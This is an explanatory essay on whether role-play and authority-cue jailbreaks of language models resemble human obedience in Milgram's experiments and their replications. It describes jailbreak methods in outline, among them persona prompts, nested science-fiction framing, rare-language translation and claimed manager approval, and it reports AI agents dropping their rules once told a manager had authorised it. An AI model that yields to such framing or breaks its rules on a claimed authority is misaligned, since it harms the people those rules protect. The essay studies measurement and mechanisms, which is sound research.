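# Do Role-Play and Authority Jailbreaks Work on AI Models the Way Social Pressure Works on People?

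## What the comparison asks, and the terms it needs

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks take no technical skill to write. They use ordinary sentences to give the model a role to play or to make the request seem to come from someone with authority. These prompts resemble the situations that social psychologists staged in the 1960s and 1970s to see whether ordinary people would mistreat a stranger. The question is whether a model gives way to a role or an authority for anything like the reasons a person does.

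After a model declines a request, the user can ask again inside a story in which the model plays a character with no scruples about the subject, and the model may then answer as that character. A persona prompt is an instruction that tells the model to speak as a given character or in a given role. A role-play jailbreak is a jailbreak that works through a persona prompt or a fictional scene. Such jailbreaks recall the mock prison that the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up at Stanford University in 1971, where students playing guards humiliated students playing prisoners.

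In the authority case, the request stays mostly the same, but its apparent source changes. A user claims to be a safety auditor, or a message tells an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that a manager has approved an exception to a rule. An authority cue is wording that presents a request as coming from, or approved by, someone with expertise or power. Such cues can be very effective. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that rule-following collapsed across its models when they were given a manager's authorization. The human parallel is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, in which 65% of participants obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what they believed were real electric shocks, up to the strongest level.

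### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts as a neural network trained to predict what comes next in an enormous number of documents. This first phase is called pre-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, point out that good prediction requires some representation of people. To continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, the network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The researchers call the characters that a network learns to simulate in this way "personas".

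Pre-training on text prediction produces a base model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. It can serve as a crude assistant if someone gives it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, because the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Post-training, the stage that follows, turns the model into a dependable assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests. Developers train the model on example dialogues and use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones, such as help with a harmful request, less likely. The result is the assistant persona, the helpful, harmless character that the model adopts by default. Marks and colleagues describe this persona as one of many characters the network can still produce, though they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

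A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Whether a model refuses is a matter of probability. It writes a reply piece by piece, sampling each piece from a range of likely continuations, so it can refuse a request one time and answer the same request the next.

Commercial products add another kind of barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model from the system around it, which may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. When a filter blocks an answer, the model may well have complied with the request. The comparison with people depends only on the model's own reply, which a test of a finished product can miss.

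### What a success rate measures

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests that a judge counts as successes. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from the success criterion, the definition of bad behaviour the judge should apply. They warn that the judge is often a poor proxy for the criterion.

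*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports results on three small models that show how poorly success can be measured by checking only that a reply contains no stock refusal phrase. One jailbreak method, which translates requests into languages that are rare in training data, succeeded in 96.0% of cases under this check and in 2.7% when a second model graded the reply's content. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final replies had only translated the request back into English. A role-play method that buries the request in layers of science fiction scored 66% on the phrase check, 37.3% with the grading model and 0% with a classifier trained on human preferences.

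The grading model scores a refusal as 0. It marks any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (*s*) and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is (*c*). The reply's score is then (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so a reply with two marks of 3 fails and a reply with a 4 and a 3 succeeds.

A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If every try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 0.01, this is 1% with one try and about 60% with 90, although the jailbreak is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless comparisons of success rates to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

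Comparisons with people are even more prone to this mistake. Milgram's 65% is the share of participants who reached the last switch on the shock machine in their one session. A model's 65% may be a share of requests, or of repeated samples from the same model, and the judge sets the criterion, so the two figures can match by coincidence.

A jailbreak's success rate also means little without the rate for the plain request. Vicuna, one of the models Nguyen and colleagues tested, gave answers that passed the grading model for 24% of harmful requests with no jailbreak. The effect of a role or an authority cue is the rise above that baseline.

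### Situational compliance and its human forms

Situational compliance is doing something one would otherwise refuse to do, because of features of the situation rather than a lasting trait. Identifying it requires comparing behavior with and without those features. The term therefore excludes a person who would have hurt a stranger unprompted and a model that answers every request.

Obedience to authority is the best-known form of social pressure. The nearest published definition is of "harmful compliance", which *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) defines as carrying out actions with negative or unethical consequences on the instruction of a higher-status authority. The paper distinguishes this from authority bias, the tendency to give a high-status source's statements more weight than their content deserves. The distinction is useful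 for jailbreaks because an authority cue could work either way. A model might treat a claim to be a safety auditor as an order, or as false but relevant evidence that the request is legitimate.

Role adoption means acting the way a person thinks an assigned role, such as guard or teacher, requires. It doesn't require an order, because the person relies on a general idea of what guards or teachers do. Demand characteristics are cues in a study that reveal what the researcher expects and so influence how participants behave. A volunteer who gathers that the study is about cruel guards may behave cruelly to be a good volunteer. All of these can occur in the same study. Milgram's participants took orders, held the role of "teacher" and knew they were in an experiment.

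Demand characteristics are an unusual problem with models because their training data include descriptions of the famous experiments and their results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gives three rival explanations for a model that repeats a group's obviously wrong answer in Solomon Asch's line-judging task: it is susceptible to social pressure, it recognises the experiment and behaves as expected, or it simply reproduces memorised statistics. Which explanation is correct remains an open question, since one of Bose's models went along with the group in 0% of trials when the prompt described a routine task and in 83.3% when it named the Asch experiment.

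### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that models comply "as people do" may mean that the outcome is the same, that changing the conditions has the same effect, or that the cause is the same. These claims need different evidence, and much of the confusion about jailbreaks comes from treating evidence for the weakest claim, that the outcome is the same, as proof of the strongest, that the cause is the same.

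The claim that the outcome is the same is about compliance rates. It gains support if a role or an authority cue raises compliance above the baseline in both people and models, by a similar amount and under comparable criteria. It fails if the cue has no effect on models, or if the effects differ greatly in size. Such support is fairly easy to find and proves little about mechanism. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) repeats a philosopher's example of two students who pass the same exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating. Models, likewise, can be made to comply with harmful requests without anything resembling social pressure. Marks and colleagues describe strings of near-gibberish, found by automated search, that have this effect.

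The claim that people and models have the same sensitivity is about moderators, which are conditions that raise or lower an effect, such as the distance of the authority or the presence of a dissenting peer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people and a model both comply 65% of the time when an authority asks for something harmful. Then the experimenters change one thing: a second person in the scene objects.

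| | No one objects | A second person objects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 30% | −35 points |
| Model | 65% | 85% | +20 points |

People and the model comply at similar rates in the first column, but they respond differently to the objection. It frees people to stop, while for the model it may only add detail to a scene that already reads like fiction, and so make compliance more likely. A safeguard based on the human response, such as inserting a dissenting voice, would make this model comply more often. A model could also comply at a very different rate from people but respond to the objection in much the same proportion, as it would if its compliance fell from 20% to 9%.

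This comparison of responses is the moderator test, and it applies to every parallel between people and models from here on. When a condition changes human compliance, the test is whether changing its counterpart for the model moves the model's compliance in the same direction and by a similar proportion. Agreement across several moderators is evidence that people and models share the same sensitivity, especially if few texts describe the human result and a model is unlikely to have memorised it. Movement in opposite directions is evidence against this, and so is a model's failure to respond at all to a condition that strongly affects people.

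The test has three practical difficulties. If a model already complies 98% of the time, its compliance rate can rise by at most 2 points, so the model may seem unresponsive only because of that limit. The difference between two changes is also harder to measure than either change alone. With 40 trials behind each figure in the table, the 95% margin of error is about 20 points for either change and about 28 for the 55-point gap between them. Finally, some conditions have no exact counterpart for a model, because a prompt can only describe events such as an experimenter leaving the room.

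Models tend to do worse on this test than on simple outcomes. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), large replication efforts found that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects from published psychology experiments, but 46% to 63% of interaction effects, in which the influence of one condition depends on another. Part of the gap may not be due to the models, because interaction effects also replicate poorly in human studies. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) notes this about its own wider gap, 76% for main effects and 27% for interactions.

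*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner case. Several models, now old, matched people's moral ratings of short scenarios almost perfectly until small changes of wording altered the meaning. In one scenario, a man cut off an elder's beard "to shame him". When this was changed to "to shave him", people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

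Results also differ between models, so a finding about "models" applies only to the ones tested. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), an authoritative tone in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) raised one model's compliance score by 0.27 and left another's almost unchanged.

The same-cause claim is that the process that produces compliance in people also produces it in models. Moderators can be evidence for this if they meet two conditions that Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005) set for human experiments in *Establishing a Causal Chain*. Independent evidence must show that the moderator affects the proposed process, and the moderator must affect the outcome only through that process. In their example, people wrote an essay against their own opinion and then shifted towards what they had written. The proposed cause of the shift was unpleasant arousal. Experimenters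 gave participants a dummy pill, telling some that it would make them tense and others that it would calm them. The first group could blame the pill for the feeling and did not shift, while the second shifted more than usual.

Prompt experiments often break the second of these conditions. Deleting the authority from a prompt also shortens it and removes words that may have their own effect, so the experiment needs a control prompt with similar wording but no authority. This control matters if, as the title of *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) suggests, most of the apparent effect of peers remains when there is no peer. Models are easier to study in one respect, though, because researchers can measure and alter a network's internal activity while it runs, which no one could do to Milgram's participants.

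A match on many moderators, together with internal evidence that a corresponding process drives the model's compliance, would be evidence for the same cause. Mismatches count against it, and so does evidence that some other process, such as recognition of a famous experiment, accounts for the behaviour. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) states that divergent behaviour implies different mechanisms, but similar behaviour does not imply shared ones. The first claim is a little too strong for a single result, since a network that simulates a human-like character may simply do it badly, as Marks and colleagues observe about some odd mistakes. A consistent pattern of mismatches is much harder to explain this way. Psychologists also still disagree about why Milgram's participants kept giving shocks, so a model could share the cause that one theory proposes and lack the cause that another does.

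## Obedience experiments on people and their repetitions

Stanley Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment in 1961 and 1962. The famous result, that 65% of participants continued to the highest shock level, comes from versions with 40 participants each. In the other versions, the share ranged from none to almost all. Researchers can test whether models respond to authority as people do by checking whether the changes that raised or lowered obedience in people have the same effect on models.

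### The basic procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers, for what they believed was a study of memory and learning at Yale University. Each man received $4.50 for coming and could keep it whatever happened next.

Each man met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant who posed as a second volunteer but worked for Milgram. The experimenter explained that scientists knew little about how punishment affects learning, so one of the two would teach and the other would learn. They drew slips from a hat, but both slips had the word "Teacher" on them, so the participant always got that role. The experimenter then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist and told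 him that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent damage.

The participant sat at a generator with 30 switches, which rose in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". He received a real 45-volt shock as a sample, but the learner never received any. The participant read out pairs of words and then tested the learner's memory of them. For every wrong answer he had to give a shock, moving up one switch each time, and the learner gave about three wrong answers for each right one.

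In this version the participant never heard the learner's voice. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then fell silent. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

If the participant balked, the experimenter replied with a prod, one of four scripted sentences urging him to go on. The first was "Please continue". In the second the experimenter said that the experiment required the participant to go on, in the third that this was "absolutely essential", and in the fourth that the participant had "no other choice". Under the script, the experimenter was to use each prod only after the one before it had failed, return to the first whenever the participant balked again, and end the session if the participant refused after the fourth. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry note in *Meta-Milgram* (2014)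 that tape recordings show the experimenter often went beyond this script.

All 40 men went to at least 300 volts. Five stopped there, nine more stopped over the next five switches, and 26 went on to 450 volts. A class of 14 psychology students had predicted that about 1% would reach 450. Many participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 laughed nervously. When Milgram asked afterwards how painful the last shocks had been for the learner, the average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale, although researchers still dispute how many participants believed the shocks were real. Nobody stopped before the learner began pounding, so his protest seems to have mattered more to those who refused than the labelled voltage.

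### Milgram's explanation: the agentic state

In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram proposed that people can act in two modes. In the autonomous mode, a person regards his actions as his own, and his conscience checks them. In the agentic state, he sees himself as an instrument of someone else's will and no longer feels responsible for what he does.

The argument for two modes begins with the evolutionary claim that groups with a hierarchy survive better than those without one. A hierarchy works only if its members can give up some control over their behaviour to the person above them. In this account, conscience exists to restrain a person's own impulses. It doesn't restrain orders in the same way, because a group whose members each weighed every order against their own standards would lose the advantage of being organised.

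According to Milgram, a person enters the agentic state when he sees someone as legitimately in charge, belongs to that person's system of authority, and receives an order that fits the authority's function. A spectator at a parade doesn't obey the colonel's order to turn left, because he is not one of the colonel's soldiers. Milgram's participants had volunteered, entered the experimenter's laboratory and heard orders that made sense in a study of punishment. Politeness, their promise to help and the awkwardness of walking out then kept them there.

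One case fits the theory especially well. After the 180-volt shock, an unemployed man whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi said he refused to take responsibility and asked who would take it if anything happened to the learner. The experimenter said that he himself was responsible. Prozi hesitated but went on, eventually reaching 450 volts while still asking someone to check whether the learner was alive.

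The evidence from the participants as a group is weaker. Milgram asked them to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2025) reports that those who obeyed to the end assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they assigned themselves. Grzyb and Doliński still defend the agentic state, arguing that people may blame themselves afterwards for something they did not feel responsible for at the time. This is possible, but the same doubt applies to some of Milgram's own evidence, because the participants who said they had only done what they were told also said so afterwards, in interviews.

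### What raised and lowered obedience

In the second version, participants could hear the learner. From the fifth version on, he also mentioned a heart condition, and most later variations used this scene. The learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, screamed from 270 and went silent after 330. The table gives results for the variations most relevant to a comparison with models. The counts come from Haslam and colleagues, except the figure for the disagreeing experimenters, which comes from Milgram's book.

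| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in another room, shouts and screams | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| The same, and learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant must hold the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
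| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| A fellow teacher presses the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Shabby office in place of Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |

When participants could choose any switch for each wrong answer, the average shock was between 45 and 60 volts, and 38 of the 40 never went above 150. Milgram ran this version to test whether people hurt the learner because they wanted to and the experiment gave them an excuse, and he found that this was mostly not the case. This version is the closest human equivalent to giving a model a plain request without a jailbreak. Compared with this version, the experimenter's orders had an effect of roughly 60 percentage points.

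Bringing the learner closer to the participant lowered obedience in steps, although adding only his voice had almost no effect. Moving the experimenter away also lowered it. When he gave orders by telephone, several participants repeatedly gave the lowest shock while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. When he came back into the room after a participant had refused, he could often get that participant to resume the shocks.

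The theory of the agentic state does not easily explain those lies, since someone who feels like an instrument has no obvious reason to sabotage the task in secret. The lies suggest that some participants wanted to spare the learner but could not face defying the experimenter in person. Grzyb and Doliński cite an analysis by Künstler (2024) that supports this reading. Versions in which a participant could stop without a confrontation had an average completion rate of 11.25%, compared with 54.61% when stopping required one. However, Künstler sorted the versions decades after the results were known, so the analysis did not test a prediction made in advance.

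In one version, there were two experimenters. When the learner demanded to be let out at 150 volts, one ordered the participant to continue and the other told him to stop. Of 20 participants, 18 stopped at once, one had already stopped, and one gave a single further shock. Some tried to work out which experimenter was senior. Haslam and colleagues count 4 of 20 as obedient here, rather than none, because they use the second part of a two-part design, but both figures are far below the baseline. An experimenter could also lose his authority by taking the learner's place. When one of two experimenters did this and demanded to be let out, 13 of 20 participants kept shocking him to the end on the other's orders.

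The version with refusing peers used three teachers, two of whom worked for Milgram. One read the questions and quit at 150 volts, and the other marked the answers and quit at 210. Both stayed in the room while the experimenter told the participant to continue alone. Of the 40 participants, 36 refused at some point, and Milgram offered several reasons that the experiment cannot separate. The peers may have put the idea of quitting into the participant's head, shown him that nothing bad followed from it, or made him ashamed to go on in front of them.

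Obedience also depended more on who gave the order than on what it said. In one version, the experimenter left the room without saying which shocks to use, and an apparent fellow volunteer proposed going up one switch at a time. Only 4 of 20 participants followed him to the end. In a related version, the experimenter put the volunteer in charge of the voltage before leaving, and 11 of 20 obeyed. Haslam and colleagues take this as a sign that explicit direction matters more than the status of the person giving it. The results also fit the idea that a person in charge can hand authority to someone else.

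To test a less prestigious setting, Milgram rented a sparsely furnished office in the industrial city of Bridgeport under the name of an invented research company. Obedience fell from 65% to 47.5%, a drop Milgram treated as too small to be reliable. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 21 points, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a large one. A recent Polish experiment that Grzyb and Doliński cite suggests a small effect, since people obeyed as much when the supposed memory study was a commercial marketing test as when it served science.

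Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the end. They then estimated how each of 14 features changed the odds of full obedience (the number who obeyed divided by the number who did not) while holding the others constant. A feature with coefficient *B* multiplies the odds by *e*^*B*. Refusing peers cut the odds to about one twelfth (*B* = −2.49), and an experimenter who gave no direction to increase the shocks cut them to about one sixteenth (*B* = −2.79). The experimenter's distance, the learner's closeness and disagreement between experimenters also had reliable effects, but the setting and the learner's heart trouble did not.

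These estimates look more precise than they are. Only one version had refusing peers and only one had disagreeing experimenters, so the estimated effect of either feature could also reflect anything else peculiar to that version. The estimate for the learner's closeness is better supported, because the results of several versions follow the order of closeness.

### Repetitions that stop at 150 volts

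Ethics committees no longer let researchers put people through the full procedure, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated the version with the heart condition on 70 adults but stopped at 150 volts, just after the learner first demanded to be let out. Participants who continue past that point are, for the first time, overriding someone who has withdrawn consent. Of Milgram's participants who went past it, 79% continued to the highest voltage.

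Uzelac and Yang's teaching text, also called *Obedience to Authority*, describes Burger's other safeguards. He screened out people who might react badly or who knew a lot of psychology, told participants several times that they could leave and keep the money, and had a clinical psychologist run the sessions with instructions to stop at signs of excessive stress. Even so, 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, against 82.5% in Milgram's version, a difference that was not statistically significant. If 79% of those people had gone on to 450 volts, as in Milgram's version, about 55% of Burger's participants (0.70 × 0.79) would have reached the end. This extrapolation assumes that people today would respond as Milgram's participants did to the screams and the silence, which Burger's participants never heard.

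Burger also tested whether seeing a peer refuse made participants less likely to obey. In a passage that Econlib (2017) quotes, he says he expected this effect because people in an unfamiliar situation look for clues about how to act, and the refusal showed them that they could stop and that stopping had no bad consequences. Yet *Replicating Milgram* reports that participants who saw the refusal obeyed as often as those who did not.

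Burger's result conflicts with one of Milgram's largest effects, but the two tests differed. Burger's participants saw one person refuse, while Milgram's saw two, the second at 210 volts, which Burger's shortened procedure never reaches. One dissenter may be too few, or dissent may take longer to have an effect. Until someone tests these possibilities, it is less certain that dissenting peers reduce obedience than Milgram's fall to 10% suggests, and a model that ignores a single objector may not be behaving differently from people.

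Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues have since run a series of shortened experiments in Poland. In the one from 2015 that Uzelac and Yang summarise, 90% of participants complied fully. Participants were three times as likely to withdraw when the learner was a woman, but so few withdrew that the difference could be due to chance. Another Polish experiment, *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, led half of its participants to expect that they would later swap places with the learner. This expectation did not make them more careful, as 18 of 20 pressed all ten switches, compared with 17 of 20 in the other half.

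In the 2025 comparison, Grzyb and Doliński noted that Milgram's "teacher" only tests the learner and punishes mistakes, without teaching him anything. They therefore had 40 participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before the test, while another 40 only tested him. They expected participants who had taught the learner to feel partly responsible for his mistakes and so be less willing to punish them.

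Thirty-six of the 40 examiners reached 150 volts, compared with 31 of the 40 teachers. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.13), and in a second analysis the results were about seven times as likely if teaching had no effect on full obedience as if it had one. The teachers hesitated more, needing a median of 0.5 prods against 0 for the examiners, and that difference was significant. Grzyb and Doliński conclude that a few minutes of teaching had a tremendous influence on behaviour, which is a far stronger claim than these results support.

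The most recent experiment in the series varied the authority's sex. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) reports that 88% of participants obeyed a female professor to the tenth switch and 90% obeyed a male one. With 80 participants split between the two, that is a difference of about one person. An online study of nearly 800 people who imagined the scene also found no difference, but it adds little because people are poor at predicting what they would do in this experiment. All 110 people Milgram asked to predict their own behaviour said they would defy the experimenter.

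The Polish figures count people who pressed the tenth switch, whereas Burger's count people who were ready to go on after hearing the learner's reaction to it. The 2025 experiment also left out the learner's demand for release. The high Polish rates therefore do not mean that Poles are more obedient than Burger's Americans. Rates near 90% also make it hard to detect factors that affect obedience. With 4 refusals among 40 examiners, 11 teachers would have had to refuse for the difference to be significant on the usual test.

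The shortened experiments confirm that most people will give painful shocks to a stranger when a scientist tells them to, at least up to 150 volts. The evidence for obedience between 150 and 450 volts, which includes Milgram's most disturbing results, still comes from the older experiments. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) note in *Shock Treatment* that none of the newer methods had asked unsuspecting people to give the maximum shock under Milgram's own procedure. To get around this problem, they immersed 14 professional actors in character and restaged five of Milgram's versions.

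### A learner who is not real

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, avoided deception by making the learner a computer-generated woman in a virtual room. All 34 participants knew she was not real. Twenty-three of them could see and hear her as she protested at the increasingly strong shocks and finally slumped forward. The other 11 met her briefly and then saw only her typed answers, with no protests. If participants asked the experimenter for guidance, he said that continuing was best for the experiment but that they could stop whenever they wanted.

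All 11 participants who only read the learner's typed answers gave the full 20 shocks, as did 17 of the 23 who could see her. This is consistent with Milgram's results on closeness, but it is weak evidence. If seeing her made no difference, all six people who stopped early would still be in the group that could see her about 7.5% of the time. The hidden learner also never complained, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of protest.

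Towards the end, the learner failed to answer a question, which the rules counted as a mistake. Participants who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the answer wrong, compared with 7 seconds for the others, and eight of them read the question out again. Their heart rates also rose during the session. Slater and colleagues conclude that people respond to such a scene as if it were real even when they are certain that it is not. This matters for any comparison with a model that may treat the same scene as a story.

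In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018), Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues found many signs that participants in a later virtual version cared about the learner. Uzelac and Yang recount that participants hesitated before giving shocks and stressed the correct answers to help her. This counts against Milgram's claim that people under authority become indifferent to those below them. It counts less against his claim about responsibility, since a person can feel sorry for someone and still think that someone else is responsible for the harm.

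### Nurses and doctors' orders

A laboratory is unfamiliar, and people there may obey partly because they don't know what else they are entitled to do. One of Milgram's participants, a nurse he calls Karen Dontz, gave every shock up to 450 volts. She told the interviewer afterwards that she knew her rights in a hospital, where she would question a doctor who ordered too large a dose, three times if necessary, and could then go to a supervisor.

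Two experiments on nurses at work had opposite results. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown man telephone hospital wards, introduce himself as a doctor and order twice the maximum labelled dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult other people as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give it.

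The second experiment changed both the nurses' knowledge of the drug and their chance to talk to colleagues, so it cannot show which made them refuse. Milgram's participants had neither advantage. In 1963, he listed both gaps among his explanations for their obedience, writing that few standards seemed to apply to such a novel situation and that participants in the closed laboratory could not talk it over with anyone else.

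## What Milgram's recordings and questionnaires show

Milgram taped most of his sessions and had participants fill in questionnaires afterwards. Yale opened his archive in 1997, and since about 2010 researchers have used it to test explanations of obedience without repeating the experiment on new people. Because Milgram didn't randomly assign participants to doubt that the shocks were real or to skip a step, the archive is weaker evidence about causes than the differences between the versions of his experiment.

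### Did participants believe in the shocks?

A participant who thought the shocks were fake did nothing he would normally refuse to do, so his session is not a case of situational compliance. Martin Orne and Charles Holland proposed in 1968 that participants recognized the deception from the laboratory setting.

In the archive, the historian Gina Perry found an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, that compared how far participants went with how firmly they believed the learner was getting painful shocks. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) report in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* that in 18 of the 23 versions, participants who fully believed this gave lower shocks on average than the others. If belief made no difference and either group was equally likely to have the lower average, 18 or more versions would show this pattern about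 0.5% of the time.

Perry and her co-authors also reanalysed 656 of the questionnaires. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that 56% of these participants refused to continue at some point, and that those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to refuse. If this is an odds ratio, as is usual in such analyses, and the two groups were about equal in size, then roughly 67% of believers refused, compared with 45% of the others, and about a third of believers went to 450 volts.

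Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reexamined Milgram's data and reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their Scientific American article *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* (2024), they write that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people who knew the shocks were fake would have been so upset.

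Much of this disagreement comes from how each side counts people who had some doubts. Perry and her co-authors compare people who fully believed the shocks were real with everyone else, so a man who thought they were probably real is grouped with one who was certain they were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 100 people who refused, 60 fully believed and 25 thought the shocks were probably real, while of 100 who obeyed, the figures were 45 and 35. The groups then differ by 15 percentage points in full belief. If everyone who leaned towards belief counts as a believer, the figures are 85% and 80%, and most people in both groups appear convinced.

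According to Niemi and colleagues, Milgram asked participants whether they had believed in the shocks only after telling them that the learner had not really received any. By then, obedient participants had a motive to remember doubts, which would excuse them, and those who had refused had a motive to remember being convinced, which made their refusal more admirable. These motives could produce Perry's pattern even if belief had no effect on behaviour. The high overall level of belief is also unreliable, because helpful participants may have wanted to assure Milgram that the deception had worked.

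Interviews that the experimenter recorded straight after the sessions avoid the delay. *Normalizing trust* (Hollander and Turowetz, 2017) analyses 91 of them, 46 with participants who had gone to the end and 45 with participants who had refused. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that 72% of the obedient participants claimed at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. One said he had figured somebody had let the learner out. Another told the experimenter he would have stepped in if it had been that serious.

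Neither man was saying that the shocks were fake. A participant could believe that the shocks hurt and still trust a Yale scientist not to let them injure anyone, especially since the experimenter had said they would cause no permanent damage. The questionnaire was about pain, while these participants were talking about harm, so belief in the shocks could be high even if many of the same people doubted the danger.

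The argument that disbelief explains obedience also has a gap. Künstler (2024), in *Understanding the Actions of Milgram’s Subjects in Terms of Anscombe’s Conception of Practices*, objects that Perry and her co-authors do not explain why a person who sees through an experiment would continue instead of leaving. Doubt removes a reason to stop, but the participant still needs a reason to continue. Some people in the virtual-reality version stopped early even though they knew the learner was not real.

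Disbelief also doesn't easily explain why obedience differed between versions of Milgram's experiment. Obedience fell sharply when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. Disbelief could explain this only if his absence made the shocks seem much more real, and there is no obvious reason why it would. Doubt probably made it easier for some participants to continue, but nobody can say how many, because participants gave their answers too late and their self-respect depended too much on what they said.

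### The order that worked worst

Milgram defined a command as a definition of an action together with insistence that someone carry it out. By that standard, his first prod, "Please continue", is only a request, as Gibson (2019), in *Obedience without orders*, points out. Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by mere authority*, had 25 people classify the four prods. Of these, 88% called the first a request and 76% called the fourth, which told participants that they had no other choice, an order. (Alexander Haslam, the first author, is not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.)

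The fourth prod was the least effective. In Burger's shortened replication, 64% of participants continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and nobody after the fourth. In a 2011 analysis reported in The Psychologist, Burger and two co-authors took this to mean that Milgram's results have less to do with obedience than with people's general tendency to act out of character in some circumstances.

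Gibson checked the recordings of two versions of Milgram's experiment and found 23 people who heard the fourth prod. Two of them gave further shocks, and one of the two went on to 450 volts. That is a very low rate, but it shows that the "nobody continued" result is false for Milgram's own participants. Commentators often apply it to them, as Robbins does in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*. Haslam and colleagues were also mistaken when they wrote that the Yale archive contained no evidence of anyone responding positively to the fourth prod.

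It is hard to tell why the fourth prod worked so badly, because the experimenter used it only on people who had just resisted the other three. At Burger's rates, about 17 of every 100 people who balked would hear it. They would be the most determined of the hundred, so any other sentence might have failed with them too.

Haslam and colleagues gave each participant only one of the prods, repeatedly, to separate the effect of a prod's wording from the effect of its place in the sequence. They also wanted to test their rival to Milgram's theory, engaged followership, which holds that people continue because they identify with the authority's goal and think it worthwhile. They told 100 unpaid volunteers that an online study would help neuroscientists understand how people associate words with images. Each volunteer saw up to 30 pictures of groups of people and had to choose one of five insulting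 words for each. The task was easy at first, when the picture showed the Ku Klux Klan, but became steadily more unpleasant, and the last picture showed a family out walking. After every picture, the volunteer read the assigned prod and clicked a button to continue or stop.

| Prod (25 people each) | Average picture reached | Finished all 30 | Completed the final questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 21.7 | 24% | 68% |
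| The experiment requires it | 26.9 | 64% | 88% |
| It is absolutely essential | 23.0 | 56% | 64% |
| There is no other choice | 19.5 | 44% | 52% |

The order came last on two of the three measures. The polite request came last on the third, finishing all the pictures, which is the most natural equivalent of reaching 450 volts. The order and the second prod differed by 20 points on that measure, less than the margin of error of about 27 points for groups of 25 people.

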